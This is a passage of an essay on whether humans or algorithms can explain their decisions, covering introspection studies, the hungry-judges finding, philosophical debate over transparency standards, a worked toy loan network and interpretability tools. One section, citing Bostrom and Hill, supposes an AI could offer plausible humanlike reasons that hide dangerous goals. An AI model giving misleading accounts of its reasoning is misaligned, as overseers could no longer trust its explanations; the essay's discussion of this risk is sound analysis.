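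However, the conditions favoured accurate reports, because all nine attributes were listed on the screen and the researchers had told participants from the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. They tested whether people knew how much weight they gave to factors they were deliberately considering, while Nisbett and Wilson tested whether people noticed the influence of factors they were not considering at all. Both results can be true, since a bank officer working from a file may accurately report that he gave more weight to missed payments than to income, yet have no idea that an accent made him read the file less generously.

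People's accuracy also ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the many traits that Morris and colleagues measured explained the differences. People who scored high on questionnaires about self-reflection and insight were no more accurate than others. So an employer cannot tell which managers know their own reasons by asking them whether they do.

Newell and Shanks's conditions, which draw partly on a 1980 article by the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, suggest that timing matters too. Ericsson and Simon argued that people can accurately report what they are attending to if they think aloud while they work or speak straight afterwards. Someone multiplying 17 by 24 in her head can say "seventeen twenties are 340" as she works, and the words match the steps. Reports become unreliable when people are asked about something they never attended to, or are asked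 for general reasons much later, because they then have to fill the gap with guesses. Rejected applicants have to ask questions of this kind, such as "Why did you turn me down last month?"

The right questions may help people remember more about how they made a choice. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the experiment with the swapped faces but changed how they asked about some of the choices. Straight after such a choice, the interviewer put the photograph face down and led the participant back through the moment of choosing, asking what she had been seeing, hearing and feeling. Whenever she began to justify or generalise, the interviewer brought her back to that moment. Participants detected the swap in 80% of these guided trials. Without guidance, they detected it about as often as participants in the original experiment.

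Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that people are usually unaware of how they decide but can learn to become aware of it. Their result supports the slightly narrower claim that a person who has spent several minutes recalling a face will remember it better, and so will notice if the photograph she turns over shows a different one. Noticing the swap doesn't prove that she was right about her reasons. Officers and recruiters also don't sit through such an interview after each decision, although an organisation that wanted better explanations from its staff could at least ask for them immediately and ask about particulars.

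### The hungry judges

Famous findings about hidden influences on decisions need as much scrutiny as the explanations they discredit. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), the source of one of the most widely repeated findings, examined more than a thousand parole rulings in Israel. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour began at about 65% after a break, fell almost to zero by the end of the session, and returned to about 65% after the judges had eaten. Many people took this to mean that judges' rulings depend on when they last ate, and that the reasons given in those rulings are not the real ones.

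But nobody had assigned prisoners to time slots at random. In *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) reported that prisoners without a lawyer, who are less likely to get parole at any time of day, tended to come up at the end of a session. In *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, Glöckner (2016) used simulations to show that judges could produce much of the pattern by planning their time sensibly. Rulings in a prisoner's favour take longer, so if judges avoid starting a long case just before a break, more of the last cases before it will be refusals.

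Hunger may still have had some effect, but this study cannot show how much, and it is weak evidence that judges don't know why they rule as they do. The size of the supposed effect should also have made readers suspicious. If hunger moved experienced judges from granting most requests to granting almost none, people would have noticed similar swings before lunch in hospitals, schools and offices.

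### Which decisions are opaque to the people who make them

The evidence for Hinton's view is strongest for perception. Wilson and Dunn, in *Self-Knowledge*, list the processes behind perception, motor learning and attitudes among the large parts of the mind that people cannot consciously access. Recognising a handwritten "2" is one example, and so is much of what happens when a radiologist glances at a scan and feels that something is wrong.

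People are probably no better at explaining their first impressions. In another of their experiments, Nisbett and Wilson showed students an interview with a teacher who spoke with a European accent. Half saw him behave warmly and half coldly. His accent and appearance were the same in both versions, but most of those who saw the warm version found them attractive, and most of those who saw the cold version found them irritating. The second group said that his accent, looks and mannerisms had made them dislike him, when in fact their dislike of him had made those traits irritating. An interviewer who says he rejected a candidate because of how she spoke could be making the same mistake.

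People can partly explain their skilled judgements. Newell and Shanks describe a doctor who bases a diagnosis on features of a mammogram. She may be aware of all the features and still be mistaken about how she combines them. She can truthfully point to a shadow on the image, and a colleague can look at it too. But if she says the shadow counted for more than the patient's age, she is describing her own thinking and may be wrong.

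People can explain their decisions best when they follow an explicit rule. A loan officer who refuses an applicant for scoring 85 points when 90 are needed can explain the refusal completely, and anyone with the points sheet can check the addition. Written deliberation is less certain but still useful. A committee that writes down its reasons while it compares candidates leaves a record that others can check for consistency with its other decisions. But the members may have settled on a favourite before they began writing, in which case the record will show only the reasons they could defend.

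Most decisions that people want explained mix several of these. The bank officer checks income against a written policy, weighs the missed payments from experience, and forms an impression during a twenty-minute conversation. He can explain the policy fully and the weighing fairly well, but he may have little idea how the conversation affected his judgement. Hinton's claim that people can't explain how they do most things is therefore right about reading digits but too sweeping about hiring, his other example. A safer claim is that people can often report the factors they meant to consider but are bad at detecting others that influenced them.

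### Why other people seem easier to understand

If people know their own reasons only in part, they should know even less about a stranger's. Yet *The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022) reports three experiments in which people demanded less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. The researchers suspected that people overestimate how well they understand other people's decisions.

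Bonezzi and colleagues tested this with a method from research on everyday objects. Most people think they know how a zip or a flush toilet works, but they become less confident when they have to explain it step by step. The researchers recruited about 400 people online for each of three experiments, which involved a judge assessing whether a prisoner would reoffend, a recruiter assessing video interviews, and a radiologist reading scans. Half of the participants read about the person and half about an algorithm doing the same job. They rated how well they understood the decision process on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Some gave the rating straight away, while others first had to explain the process in detail and write "GAP" wherever they didn't know something.

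| Who makes the decision | Average rating given straight away | Average rating after explaining | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 | 2.13 |
| Algorithm assessing prisoners | 3.96 | 3.03 | 0.93 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 | 2.18 |
| Algorithm assessing applicants | 4.15 | 2.94 | 1.21 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 | 1.75 |
| Algorithm reading scans | 3.17 | 2.61 | 0.56 |

Having to explain lowered ratings for people much more than ratings for algorithms. Ratings fell by about 1.4 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual ratings spread around their average) for the judge and by about 0.5 for the corresponding algorithm. Bonezzi and colleagues report a partial eta squared of 0.02 to 0.03 for the gap between these two effects, which means that the extra fall for humans accounted for 2% to 3% of the variation in ratings that the study's other factors did not explain.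 The illusion is clear on average, but it would not help much in predicting what any one person will say.

The researchers favour projection as the explanation. People who wonder how a judge decides imagine how they would decide, and mistake the result for knowledge of the judge. They are less inclined to do this with software. In a further experiment, Bonezzi and colleagues told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to tell whether a prisoner will reoffend, and told others that it is very difficult. Those told it was easy lowered their ratings of how well they understood the judge by 1.38 points after having to explain the judge's method. Those told it was difficult lowered theirs by only 0.48, because they had claimed less understanding to begin with. For the algorithm, the drop in ratings did not differ significantly between the two groups.

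Another experiment interfered with projection directly by having some participants first write about what made them different from a radiologist. Their ratings then fell by only 0.36 points, compared with 1.06 for the other participants. Again, there was no similar effect for the algorithm. Some of the illusion remained, so projection is probably only part of the cause.

Bonezzi and colleagues describe both people and algorithms as black boxes, but their experiments don't establish this, because they measured how well people felt they understood a decision-maker, not how much they knew. Projection can also be a source of knowledge. Someone who imagines being a judge, and concludes that a record of violence would worry her, has probably guessed correctly about most judges, because she has a lot in common with them. She would have much less reason to trust the same guess about a neural network.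 The participants had no information about how any particular judge or algorithm worked, and no chance to ask. They were overconfident, but this doesn't mean that they would have learned as little from questioning a judge as from looking at a network's weights.

Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, found a similar illusion about doctors in experiments with 2,699 people. Participants thought they understood doctors' medical decisions better than algorithms' decisions, and this made them more reluctant to use the algorithms. A brief explanation of how an algorithm reaches its decisions made them more willing. Such explanations also worked in online advertisements for an app that checks for skin cancer. This is encouraging if the algorithm is good, but the explanation doesn't make it more accurate, and a company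 could use the same explanation to sell a bad one.

### What people choose when they cannot have both

People may overrate their understanding of human experts and still have good reasons to want explanations from machines. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger et al., 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 participants. They wanted AI systems to be interpretable in a wide range of uses, especially when the stakes were high or the system was allocating something scarce. But when they had to choose between an interpretable system and a more accurate one, they tended to prefer accuracy, most strongly in those same cases.

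This seems to support LeCun, who also put good predictions first. But answers to a questionnaire about imaginary systems are fairly weak evidence, because most participants have had little reason to think about what they would lose. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer et al., 2021) describes two UK citizens' juries that gave people more time to think. Each had 18 members of the public, who spent five days on the subject. The jurors compared AI systems that differed in accuracy and in how well they could explain their decisions, and voted on which they preferred in each of four situations.

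The jurors favoured accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but gave explanation at least as much weight for recruitment and criminal justice. Some argued that explanations let people learn how to do better next time and make it easier to find and correct a system's biases. Thirty-six people are too few to represent a country, but their distinction makes sense. A patient with a stroke mainly needs the correct diagnosis, and doctors will usually find out whether it was correct. A rejected applicant who wants to improve or object needs to know what counted against her.

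All these choices assume that the opaque system is more accurate. Bonezzi and colleagues make the same assumption when they warn that society may lose out by demanding more transparency from algorithms than from less accurate people. Young (2022) discussed their study for the British Psychological Society in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable*, and called "yet more accurate" an important qualifier. She thought that clear evidence of greater accuracy in hiring, healthcare and punishment would persuade sceptics more than pointing out that human experts are inscrutable too.

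## The argument that machines are held to a double standard

People demand less transparency from human experts than from algorithms, partly because they overestimate how well they understand other people. If they have no better reason, the stricter demand on algorithms looks unfair. Hinton relied on this thought without spelling it out. John Zerilli, Alistair Knott, James Maclaurin and Colin Gavaghan turned it into a full argument in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, and several philosophers have since tried to answer them.

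### What a judge's reasons leave out

In 2018 a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the UK parliament, called it unacceptable to deploy an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could fully explain its decisions. The committee wanted regulators to be able to require more transparent systems in some fields, even if those systems were less accurate. In draft guidelines, the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, discussed making a system's internal processes traceable.

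Zerilli and colleagues reply that nobody asks a judge to explain how her brain works. A judge passing sentence may say that she gave more weight to the defendant's previous convictions than to his remorse. The defendant then knows how she weighed the two, but neither of them knows how her brain arrived at those weights. A judge may also first decide what outcome is fair and then look for a precedent to support it. In common law countries, appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible, because only the trial judge saw the witness. So even the most closely supervised human decisions contain parts that hardly anyone can review.

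Philosophers call thinking about what to do practical reasoning. At this level, people justify their actions to each other with short reasons. In one of the article's examples, Mary stays at home on Saturday night because she spent too much last week and is saving for a house. An account of her neurons would not improve this explanation. Zerilli and colleagues think official decisions have the same structure with more at stake, and that unnecessary technical detail makes an explanation worse because the listener has to search for the part that matters. They conclude that someone who demands an account of a machine's internal workings is asking for more than people have ever supplied, and for something most applicants could not use.

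This argument is more convincing when the explanation is for an applicant than when it is for an auditor or engineer. A friend who wonders where Mary was on Saturday doesn't need to know about her brain chemistry, but a doctor who suspects depression might. The article acknowledges that an explanation can be adequate for one audience and useless to another.

### What the system "believes" and "wants"

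Zerilli and colleagues borrow an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett to say what machines should supply instead. Dennett distinguished three ways of explaining and predicting what something does. An engineer explaining a chess computer from the physical stance describes the currents in its chips. A programmer taking the design stance describes how the program searches through possible moves and scores them. An opponent taking the *intentional stance* says that the computer wants to save its queen and believes that a bishop is threatening it. The opponent can often predict the next move this way without knowing anything about chips or code. For Dennett, the intentional stance applies only when talk of beliefs and wants makes a system's behaviour reliably predictable and adds something that the other stances don't provide.

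People nearly always explain each other's behavior from the intentional stance, as Mary's friends do when they mention her savings. Zerilli and colleagues argue that explanations of algorithms should take a similar form. As models, they use four styles of explanation collected by the computer scientist Reuben Binns and colleagues. The examples here are for a driver who did not qualify for the cheapest car insurance.

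| Style of explanation | What the driver might learn |
|---|---|
| The influence of each factor | Driving at night raised her predicted risk of an accident considerably, and her monthly mileage raised it a little. Her age and experience lowered it a lot. |
| How similar groups fared | Of the drivers who regularly drive at night, 26% qualified for the cheapest insurance. |
| A similar past case | Claire, a 38-year-old who did a quarter of her trips at night, had an accident within a year. |
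| What would have changed the result | She would have qualified if no more than 10% of her driving had been at night. |

An insurer can produce all four without showing anyone its code, and most drivers would find them more helpful than a file of weights. But it is a stretch to say these explanations describe what the system believes and wants. Zerilli and colleagues concede that for computers, the items in such explanations will normally be elements of a programming language, not beliefs and desires. The table also leaves out the justification they consider so important. A nurse who drives home at 3 a.m. learns that her night trips counted against her, but not why it is fair to charge her more for working nights, which someone at the insurance company would have to defend.

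### Hill's version and the original

Scott Hill condenses the argument into two premises and a conclusion. In Hill's version:

1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If they are, then the concern that opaque AI should be more transparent is mistaken.
3. So the concern is mistaken.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject at least one of them. But it is less qualified than the conclusion Zerilli and colleagues draw in the original article. They write that they too want more transparency from algorithms and that there should be a right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions, but they dispute what form the explanation should take.

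They also think the standard should depend on what is at stake, not on who or what decides. Parole decisions would need regular independent checks on how well the decision-maker performs, whether it is a board or a program. A system that recommends films might need only some kind of certificate before it is sold. But they accept one reason to be stricter with machines. If algorithms could become far more accurate and less discriminatory than people, regulators might reasonably insist on the best that algorithms can do.

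Hill's first premise represents the article more fairly. The article's abstract has the cautious aim of showing where AI does a little worse or better than people, but its conclusion makes the stronger claim that humans cannot give us any explanation that AI cannot. Critics have mostly attacked this stronger claim. Someone could give it up and still hold that a borrower who is refused a loan should get reasons she can use rather than a description of the network's layers.

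### Reasons that people live up to

In 2022 the philosopher Uwe Peters disputed the claim that human decisions are as opaque as a machine's. He accepted that people often misreport why they did something, but argued that giving a reason also commits them to acting on it in future. Philosophers call this effect *mindshaping*.

Suppose a recruiter rejects Ana on Monday and says that two years' experience is too little for the job. Her real reason is that she didn't warm to Ana, though she doesn't realise this. On Thursday she interviews Ben, who also has two years' experience and whom she likes. If she or a colleague remembers what she said on Monday, she has to turn Ben down as well or explain how his case differs. Either way, her stated reason now influences her decisions, even if it didn't influence the first one.

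Peters cites follow-ups to the experiment in which researchers secretly swapped photographs of faces. When participants later chose between the same two photographs, they tended to pick the face they had given reasons for, not the one they had originally preferred. In another experiment, Strandberg and colleagues asked people to rate statements about policy, then misled some of them about which view they had supported. Many didn't notice and defended the opposite of the view they had expressed. Their attitudes were still changed a week later, especially among those who had given reasons.

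These results show that people stand by a choice once they have defended it. Peters's argument requires that they also stand by the reason and apply it to new cases. A man who praised a woman's dark hair may keep choosing her photograph without preferring dark-haired strangers the following week. Peters also argues that people criticise anyone who acts against their stated reasons, and that because such criticism is rare, most people must act consistently with the reasons they give. But the criticism could be rare because nobody compares the cases. Ana has never heard of Ben, and unless someone at the firm keeps records, the recruiter may have forgotten what she told Ana.

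Even where mindshaping works, it comes too late for Ana, who still has a false account of why she was rejected, though it may help later applicants. If a bank officer who disliked an accent writes "income too low" and then holds himself to judging every applicant by income, the accent will influence him less than before. But people can also commit themselves to a bad reason, as the participants in the photograph experiment did when they kept a preference they had acquired through a card trick.

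Peters also makes an argument about where intuitions come from. A doctor's snap judgement may have begun as rules that her teachers explained and defended, which she practised until she could apply them without thinking. Those reasons shaped her habit even if she has since forgotten them. A neural network finds its own patterns in the data, and people may never have had a reason for using them. Peters admits that people absorb prejudices in the same way as professional norms, so this argument favours the doctor only if her training was good.

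Peters claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent than those of machines, and he knew of no study that had compared how well human and machine explanations predict later decisions. One clear case is enough to refute the claim that machines are always at least as transparent as people, but a bank can't tell from it whether its own officers are more transparent than its network. In *Living with Uncertainty* (2024), Peters also argues that people can trust science done with AI without full transparency. He was answering Inkeri Koskinen, who holds that opaque AI leaves no rational basis for the trust between scientists on which research depends.

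### Could a machine keep to its stated reasons?

Tools that explain opaque models usually vary the inputs, record the outputs, and fit a simpler description to the results. Peters imagines such a tool attached to a system that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. The tool reports that age was decisive, but the system relies on ethnicity, which is correlated with age in the records. A parole officer who had given age as the reason would be under some pressure to go by age next time. The tool's report has no effect on the system, which goes on using ethnicity until a programmer notices.

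Peters thought engineers had good reason to leave the simple description and the complex model unconnected. The description leaves out most of what makes the model accurate, so forcing the model to match it would make the model less accurate. If the description were good enough to decide every case, the bank or prison service could use it instead of the opaque model.

The philosopher Vojko Strahovnik has suggested connecting an opaque system to an explainable one, in his chapter of Strahovnik and Miklavčič's *Beyond Algorithms* (2025). The opaque system would propose a decision and the explainable one would check it. If they disagreed, people could investigate and update the explainable system, or the explainable system's decision could override the opaque one's.

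Simply overriding the network is open to Peters's objection. Suppose a network and a points sheet disagree about 50 loan applicants out of 1,000. If the bank always follows the sheet, it lends to the same people it would have chosen using the sheet alone, and the network has made no difference. Investigating the disagreements is more promising. Staff might look at the 50 cases and find that the sheet gives too little weight to steady freelance work, which the network has learned to recognise. They could then change the sheet and announce the new rule. Future applicants would be judged by a rule that the bank had stated and would keep to, and the bank would use the network to find mistakes in the rule.

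Engineers can also guarantee one property of a network without explaining everything it does. For instance, they can build it so that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score if everything else stays the same. This may make the network slightly less accurate, but the property will hold for every applicant, which the recruiter cannot guarantee. So Peters has found a real difference between people and AI systems as engineers usually build them, though his wording allows that the difference may not last. A machine won't feel embarrassed when someone points out an inconsistency, but the people who run it can feel embarrassed and correct it.

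Strahovnik made his proposal as part of a different reply to the double standard argument. He agrees that people and machines should meet the same standard, but thinks supporters of Zerilli and colleagues set it too low by treating human reasons as stories made up afterwards. In his view, reasons can guide a decision from the background without being conscious at the time. If so, an experienced loan officer who later explains her decision is describing considerations that did influence her, even if she can't recover all of them. He bases this view on a theory of how the mind works, not on new experiments, though the study in which people chose between rental homes gives it some support.

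Strahovnik thinks the equivalent for a bank's network is to examine which units in its last layers activate each other, and that just fitting rules to its outputs would be making up reasons after the fact. Like Zerilli and colleagues, he starts from equal standards, but he ends up asking to look inside the machine, which they wanted to avoid. How strict an equal standard is depends on how well people know their own reasons.

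### Whether human opacity is safer

Hill allows that opaque AI may be as transparent as people, but he denies that this would be good enough. People get by with limited transparency, he argues, because the hidden part of human thinking is stable, much the same in everyone, and comparatively safe. It evolved slowly and in similar environments. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and pursue whatever goals their developers set, so their hidden workings may be stranger and more dangerous.

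Hill's most extreme example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who feared that a powerful AI might pursue a harmless-sounding instruction by turning the universe into paper clips. No person would do that, however little they understood their own motives. Hill doesn't claim that an AI would, but he argues that someone who fears it won't be reassured if the AI can give plausible, humanlike reasons for its decisions, since those reasons could hide what they fear.

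A medical example is a better test because it doesn't depend on predictions about superhuman machines. *Update Opacity* (2026) describes an imaginary AI system that helps hospitals decide how to treat stroke patients and when to transfer them. New firmware on the hospitals' CT scanners slightly changes the images, so the system's provider retrains it on recent cases and adjusts the threshold at which it makes a recommendation. The system now performs better overall, but it recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients with moderate stroke scores, and more of its borderline recommendations flip. Experienced staff notice that the night-time alerts have changed. A doctor who had learned when to rely on the system has to learn again, and may not know that anyone has altered it.

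*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) considers whether it is another double standard to complain about updates to machines when human experts also update their knowledge. It answers that doctors can be asked why they are treating a patient differently from a similar one last month. Their answers may be wrong, for the reasons psychologists have found, but if a doctor cites a guideline that came out in March, her colleagues can look it up. Stroke specialists across a whole network of hospitals also don't all change their judgement overnight because of a scanner upgrade.

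The stroke example supports Hill's claim that machines can change faster and less visibly than people, but it gives less support to the idea that the remedy is to understand the network. *Update Opacity* suggests that even a small banner with the date of the latest update would help. The hospitals could also insist on testing each new version on old cases before using it, or keep the old version. A network that nobody retrains also has the consistency that Hinton found lacking in radiologists.

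Hill's other worry is that AI will discriminate in new ways that are harder to detect. For example, a hiring system might mark applicants down for long pauses between questions on an online form. This could penalise people with dyslexia, and an auditor who checked for bias by race, sex and age would miss it. The auditor would have a better idea of where to look for bias in human recruiters.

Familiar prejudices also do a great deal of harm, and people hide them, often from themselves. If a recruiter rejects an applicant because of her race, it doesn't help her that sociologists could have predicted it. Human prejudice may be stable partly because it is hard to remove. Zerilli and colleagues point out that someone who has learned to fear a minority may keep the prejudice even when shown evidence against it. If a face-recognition system fails on Asian faces because its developers trained it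 mostly on white ones, they can add more photographs of Asian faces. Zerilli and colleagues acknowledge that records reflecting years of discriminatory policing are harder to correct, but the bias in them still comes from what people did.

Some machines also have long records. A bank might have used one unchanged scoring network on a million applicants over ten years, and know how many of those it accepted repaid. No loan officer could have that much experience. Hill writes that if there were only one kind of opaque AI, which changed slowly and which people had long found predictable, there might be no relevant difference between it and a person. He adds that nobody should entrust decisions to people as varied and changeable as AI systems are. On his view, people and machines face the same standard, and most AI systems happen to fail it. That standard gives regulators a reason to be strict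 with systems that are new, unusual or frequently retrained, but much less reason to be strict with the bank's old network.

Hill also moves quickly from the claim that a machine's hidden processes are riskier than a person's to the claim that machines should be transparent. If the first claim is true, people need more protection from machines, but they might get it from stricter tests, or from limits on what a machine may do without a person's approval. Hill needs to show that transparency works better than these measures or adds something to them.

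### When more can be asked of engineers

In 2022, the philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argued that algorithms should meet a higher standard than people in two kinds of situation.

In the first, people need to know about a system's design. Their example is Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max that crashed and killed 189 people. Software on the aircraft adjusted its angle in flight and relied heavily on a single sensor. The sensor sent a false signal, and the software pushed the nose down. Anyone who wants to prevent the next crash needs to know that one faulty sensor was enough to cause this, which is a fact about the software's design. It doesn't help them to hear, from the intentional stance, that the software "believed" the plane was climbing and "decided" to correct it.

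Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that design can help explain what people do, too. When someone with a neurological disorder shouts obscenities, the disorder explains it better than any wish to insult people. But scientists understand the design of the brain much less well than engineers understand the design of most algorithms, and nobody can rewire a brain at will. Engineers choose how an algorithm is built, so they bear more responsibility for what it does. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that stricter standards for algorithms should be the default, but that other considerations, such as the value of a powerful but opaque system, can outweigh it.

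The crash is a strong case for design explanations and a weaker one for opening up neural networks. The aircraft's software was conventional code, with rules that engineers had written and could read. The crucial fact was also simple enough to state without listing any weights. Investigators ask similar questions about people. After a pilot makes a mistake, they look beyond what the pilot believed to training, tiredness and the layout of the cockpit.

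The other situation arises when nobody can describe what a network is doing in terms of beliefs and reasons. Günther and Kasirzadeh imagine a network that looks for dogs in pictures, working from 1,200 numbers that represent the colours of pixels. Deep inside, it combines some of these numbers into a feature such as

x₁⁷ × (1/x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅

and this feature largely decides whether it reports a dog. No belief that a person could hold corresponds to the formula. An engineer might find that the network would have given a different answer for one picture if the second pixel had been blue. But the same change may make no difference to the next picture, so "it believes that blue there means a dog" fails Dennett's requirement that such talk should predict behaviour. Günther and Kasirzadeh call such a network a *proper black box*. They argue that explanations in terms of its design are then the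 only genuine ones available, so people have to ask for those.

But a person can't state her rule for recognising dogs or Hinton's handwritten "2" either. The intentional stance therefore can't fully explain perception in people or in networks. The difference is that engineers can examine the network's design afterwards, though they may not learn anything useful from a formula like this one. The formula is also an invented example, so it isn't evidence of how common such features are in real networks.

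A more general argument underlies both cases and seems harder to answer. Zerilli and colleagues agree that transparency is valuable when it takes little effort to provide. If that's right, and engineers can provide some kinds of it more easily than people can, it isn't inconsistent to ask engineers for more. A tax inspector may expect a supermarket with computerised tills to account for every sale, and accept a rougher record from a farmer selling eggs at the gate. Günther and Kasirzadeh also mention, without developing the idea, that people have a right to privacy and machines don't. Even if a scanner could read a loan officer's motives, the officer might reasonably refuse to be scanned.

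*Beyond Explanation* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the right to test a decision. Somebody acting for an applicant can rerun an algorithm with one fact changed, as in the loan example. An algorithm also treats thousands of cases in the same way, so its errors form patterns that others can detect. Applicants need these tests more when an algorithm makes the decision, because a lawyer can cross-examine an officer but not an algorithm. In high-risk fields, licensed representatives would run the tests, and firms wouldn't have to publish the insides of their models. The proposal would hold machines to a standard that can't be applied to people, while still respecting Zerilli and colleagues' objection to demanding the internals.

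Scale is the least convincing of these grounds for treating machines differently. Zerilli and colleagues note that a supreme court's ruling binds a whole country, and that a leader who can send an army to war affects far more people than most algorithms do. They would apply a higher standard in all of these cases because the stakes are higher. This seems right, and it implies that a network that decides a million loan applications should be compared with the bank's lending policy rather than with a single loan officer. People can reasonably expect more justification for a policy than for one decision.

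### Asking more of people

An accusation of inconsistency leaves open which standard should change. A teacher who marks boys' essays more strictly than girls' can become fair by being more lenient with the boys or stricter with the girls. Similarly, someone who agrees that people and machines should meet the same standard can relax the demands on machines, as Hinton did, or raise those on people. Zerilli and colleagues' own rule permits raising the demands on people, because it requires the strictest checks wherever the stakes are high, including when a person decides.

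Banks could ask much more of their loan officers than they usually do. If officers recorded their reasons immediately, managers could compare these with later decisions, which would support the self-regulation Peters describes. A bank could also test its officers much as engineers test a network. It might give 20 officers 50 old applications each and change the names on a random half so that the applicants seem to belong to a minority. No officer would see two versions of the same file. If the officers approved 62% of the applications with the original names and 51% of the others, the names had probably influenced them.

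The bank could rerun a network to find out which applicants had been refused a loan because of their name. It still couldn't do that with its officers, but it could remove the names from the files before the officers saw them, whatever reasons they gave for their decisions.

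## What can be seen inside a model and what it says about itself

Engineers can copy a network, give it the same case with one fact changed, and record every number inside it as it works. Nobody can do any of this with a loan officer's brain, which suggests that machines are less of a black box than people. The size of that advantage depends on how much anyone can learn from the numbers. Language models also give reasons in words, as people do, and those reasons can be just as false.

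### Changing one fact and running the network again

A real loan network has thousands of weights, but a network with two units is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the bank's network uses three facts about each applicant, and that training has produced these formulas:

- Unit A = 0.1 × income in thousands of pounds − 2
- Unit B = 0.5 × missed payments − 0.1 × years in the job
- Total = 0.8 × A − 1.2 × B − 0.08

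If either unit's value is negative, the network replaces it with zero. It then turns the total into a score between 0 and 1 with the function 1/(1 + e^(−total)), and the bank refuses anyone who scores below 0.5.

The woman in the loan example earns £30,000 and has spent eleven years in her job. If she missed four payments, unit A is 1.0, unit B is 0.9, and the total is −0.36, which gives a score of 0.41. An engineer can change one fact at a time.

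| Change to her file | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | Refused |
| £1,000 more income | 0.43 | Refused |
| £4,500 more income | 0.50 | Accepted |
| One more year in the job | 0.44 | Refused |
| Three missed payments | 0.56 | Accepted |
| Two missed payments | 0.67 | Accepted |
| No missed payments | 0.67 | Accepted |

She would have got the loan with one fewer missed payment. Going from two missed payments to none would have made no difference, because unit B is already zero at two. For a man with the same income and four missed payments but 25 years in his job, unit B is zero from the start, so his missed payments have no effect on his result. "Missed payments count against you" is therefore true of her but not of him. The engineer can get an exact answer about how the model treats each applicant, which psychologists cannot get about how a person would.

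### Looking for discrimination

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) argues that discrimination should be easier to prove when an algorithm is involved. A manager accused of discriminating may lie or may not know why he made his choice, but investigators can rerun an algorithm.

They can also look at how the algorithm was built. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish the "screener", which scores applicants, from the "trainer", which uses past data to build a screener that predicts a chosen outcome. A gap between groups may come from the choice of outcome, the inputs, the screening rule, or disadvantages people suffered before they applied.

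Suppose a firm's screening model picks 30% of the men who apply for sales jobs and 20% of the women. Investigators change the recorded sex on every application and run the model again, but the gap hardly changes. They then find that the engineers trained it to predict first-year revenue. When they retrain it to predict revenue per hour worked, the gap falls from ten percentage points to four. Most of the gap came from the choice to predict total revenue, which favoured people who could work long hours. A court can now consider whether the firm had a good reason for that choice.

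Hiding a sensitive fact from an algorithm can even make it less fair. In an example from Kleinberg and colleagues, teachers' racial bias leads them to write weaker recommendation letters for some college applicants. A program needs data on race to detect that these students get better grades at college than their letters suggest, and to adjust its predictions.

None of this works unless the firm keeps the training data, the screener and a record of the chosen outcome, and lets investigators use them. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that without such rules, discrimination could become even harder to detect. The records also won't reveal motives, so if a manager chose first-year revenue because he expected it to keep women out, investigators will still have to question a person to learn that. The article makes a good case for what investigators could do when algorithms are well regulated, but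 it doesn't count how many cases have been won this way.

### Why access to the numbers is not enough

Critics reply that people can have every number in a model and still not understand it. Kleinberg and colleagues partly agree. They write that nobody can find out what an algorithm will do by reading its code, so people have to run it.

Running a model shows only how it treats the inputs that somebody tries. If a loan file has twenty yes-or-no facts, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible files, and a computer can score them all. But a language model might read a one-page letter from each applicant, and there are far too many possible letters to try. Someone who understood how the model worked could predict how it would treat a kind of letter that nobody had tested.

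We can understand the small network above in this way. Unit B stands for missed payments not yet offset by a long time in one job, and anyone who knows this can predict how the network will treat new applicants. Individual units in large networks seldom have such a clear meaning, so researchers in *interpretability*, the study of what goes on inside networks, look for meaningful patterns spread across many units.

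### Finding a concept and replacing it

A language model turns each word or piece of a word into a long list of numbers called activations, which it updates layer by layer until it produces the next word. Researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a *direction*, a pattern across many of these numbers. One way to find such a pattern is to fit a formula, called a linear probe, that separates the activations for texts about spiders, for example, from those for other texts. This takes little computing power, but researchers have to decide in advance what to look for, and the probe may detect information that the model never uses. Another way is to have a program break the activations down into a few patterns from a large dictionary that it learns by itself. This takes a lot of computing power, and someone still has to work out what each pattern stands for, for instance by reading the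 texts that activate it most.

Researchers test whether a pattern matters by changing it and letting the model continue. This is the same test as changing the income in a loan file, except that they make the change halfway through the calculation.

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, took this further in July 2026. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a tiny change to the activations h at one layer would affect the activations at the final layer. It averages this effect over a thousand prompts:

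J = average of (∂h_final / ∂h_layer)

Multiplying a set of activations by J and then applying the model's usual last step gives a ranked list of the words those activations make the model more likely to write, immediately or later. Averaging over many prompts separates a general tendency to use a word from the effects of a particular sentence.

In one test, the researchers asked the model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in neither the question nor the answer, but the researchers found it in the middle layers with the lens. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the pattern for "ant" and changed nothing else, the answer changed from 8 to 6. This shows that the model used "spider" to reach its original answer.

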